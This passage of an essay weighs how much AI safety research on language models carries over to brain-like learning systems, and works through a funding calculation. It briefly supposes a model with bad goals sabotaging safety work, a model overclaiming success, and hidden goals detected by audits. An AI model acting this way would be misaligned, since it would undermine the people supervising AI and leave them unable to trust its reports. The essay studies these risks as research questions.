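Language-model safety research could also help indirectly, because language models will probably help build and supervise the next kind of AI. A model with bad goals could sabotage that work, and one that claims success too easily could also do a lot of damage. Trustworthy models would be better assistants, though they would also help people who only want the new AI to be more capable. Byrnes doubts that even trustworthy models could supervise the new AI for long. To follow what a continuously learning system is doing, the supervisor would have to learn the same new ideas it does, which might change the supervisor's own motives.

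A commenter on his post is more hopeful, arguing that language models with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning and long-term memory would have most of the later system's dangerous abilities, so researchers could practice on them. The commenter still finds the last step frightening, when developers combine all the pieces for the first time.

Much of this disagreement is about how quickly the new AI would improve. Tests and experiments are most useful on a system that is at least as capable as today's models but not vastly superhuman. If weaker versions come first, as Greenblatt expects, researchers will have time to adapt their methods. Byrnes estimates two years at most, which would leave them much less time.

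The answer affects where a funder should put the next dollar. Suppose quadrupling the money for safety work doubles its benefit, so the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount already spent. Suppose also that language-model safety has had 100 times as much money as brain-like safety, and that the two paradigms are equally dangerous. Weighted by each paradigm's chance of leading, the next dollar is worth 0.7 / √100 = 0.07 for language models and 0.15 / √1 = 0.15 for brain-like learners, so the less-funded field is the better choice.

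If 5% of the language-model work carried over, the brain-like field would in effect have had six units of money instead of one. The next dollar there would be worth only 0.15 / √6, or about 0.06, and language models would be the better choice again. But this calculation treats all safety work as interchangeable, and researchers can't learn what reward to write from tests for hidden goals, however many good ones they have. Funders who want to prepare for several paradigms should therefore look for problems that language-model research doesn't address, and reward design is the clearest example.

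Researchers could measure some of the carryover now. They could train a small MuZero-style agent with a hidden goal, give it to teams that audit language models, and see which of their methods find the goal.
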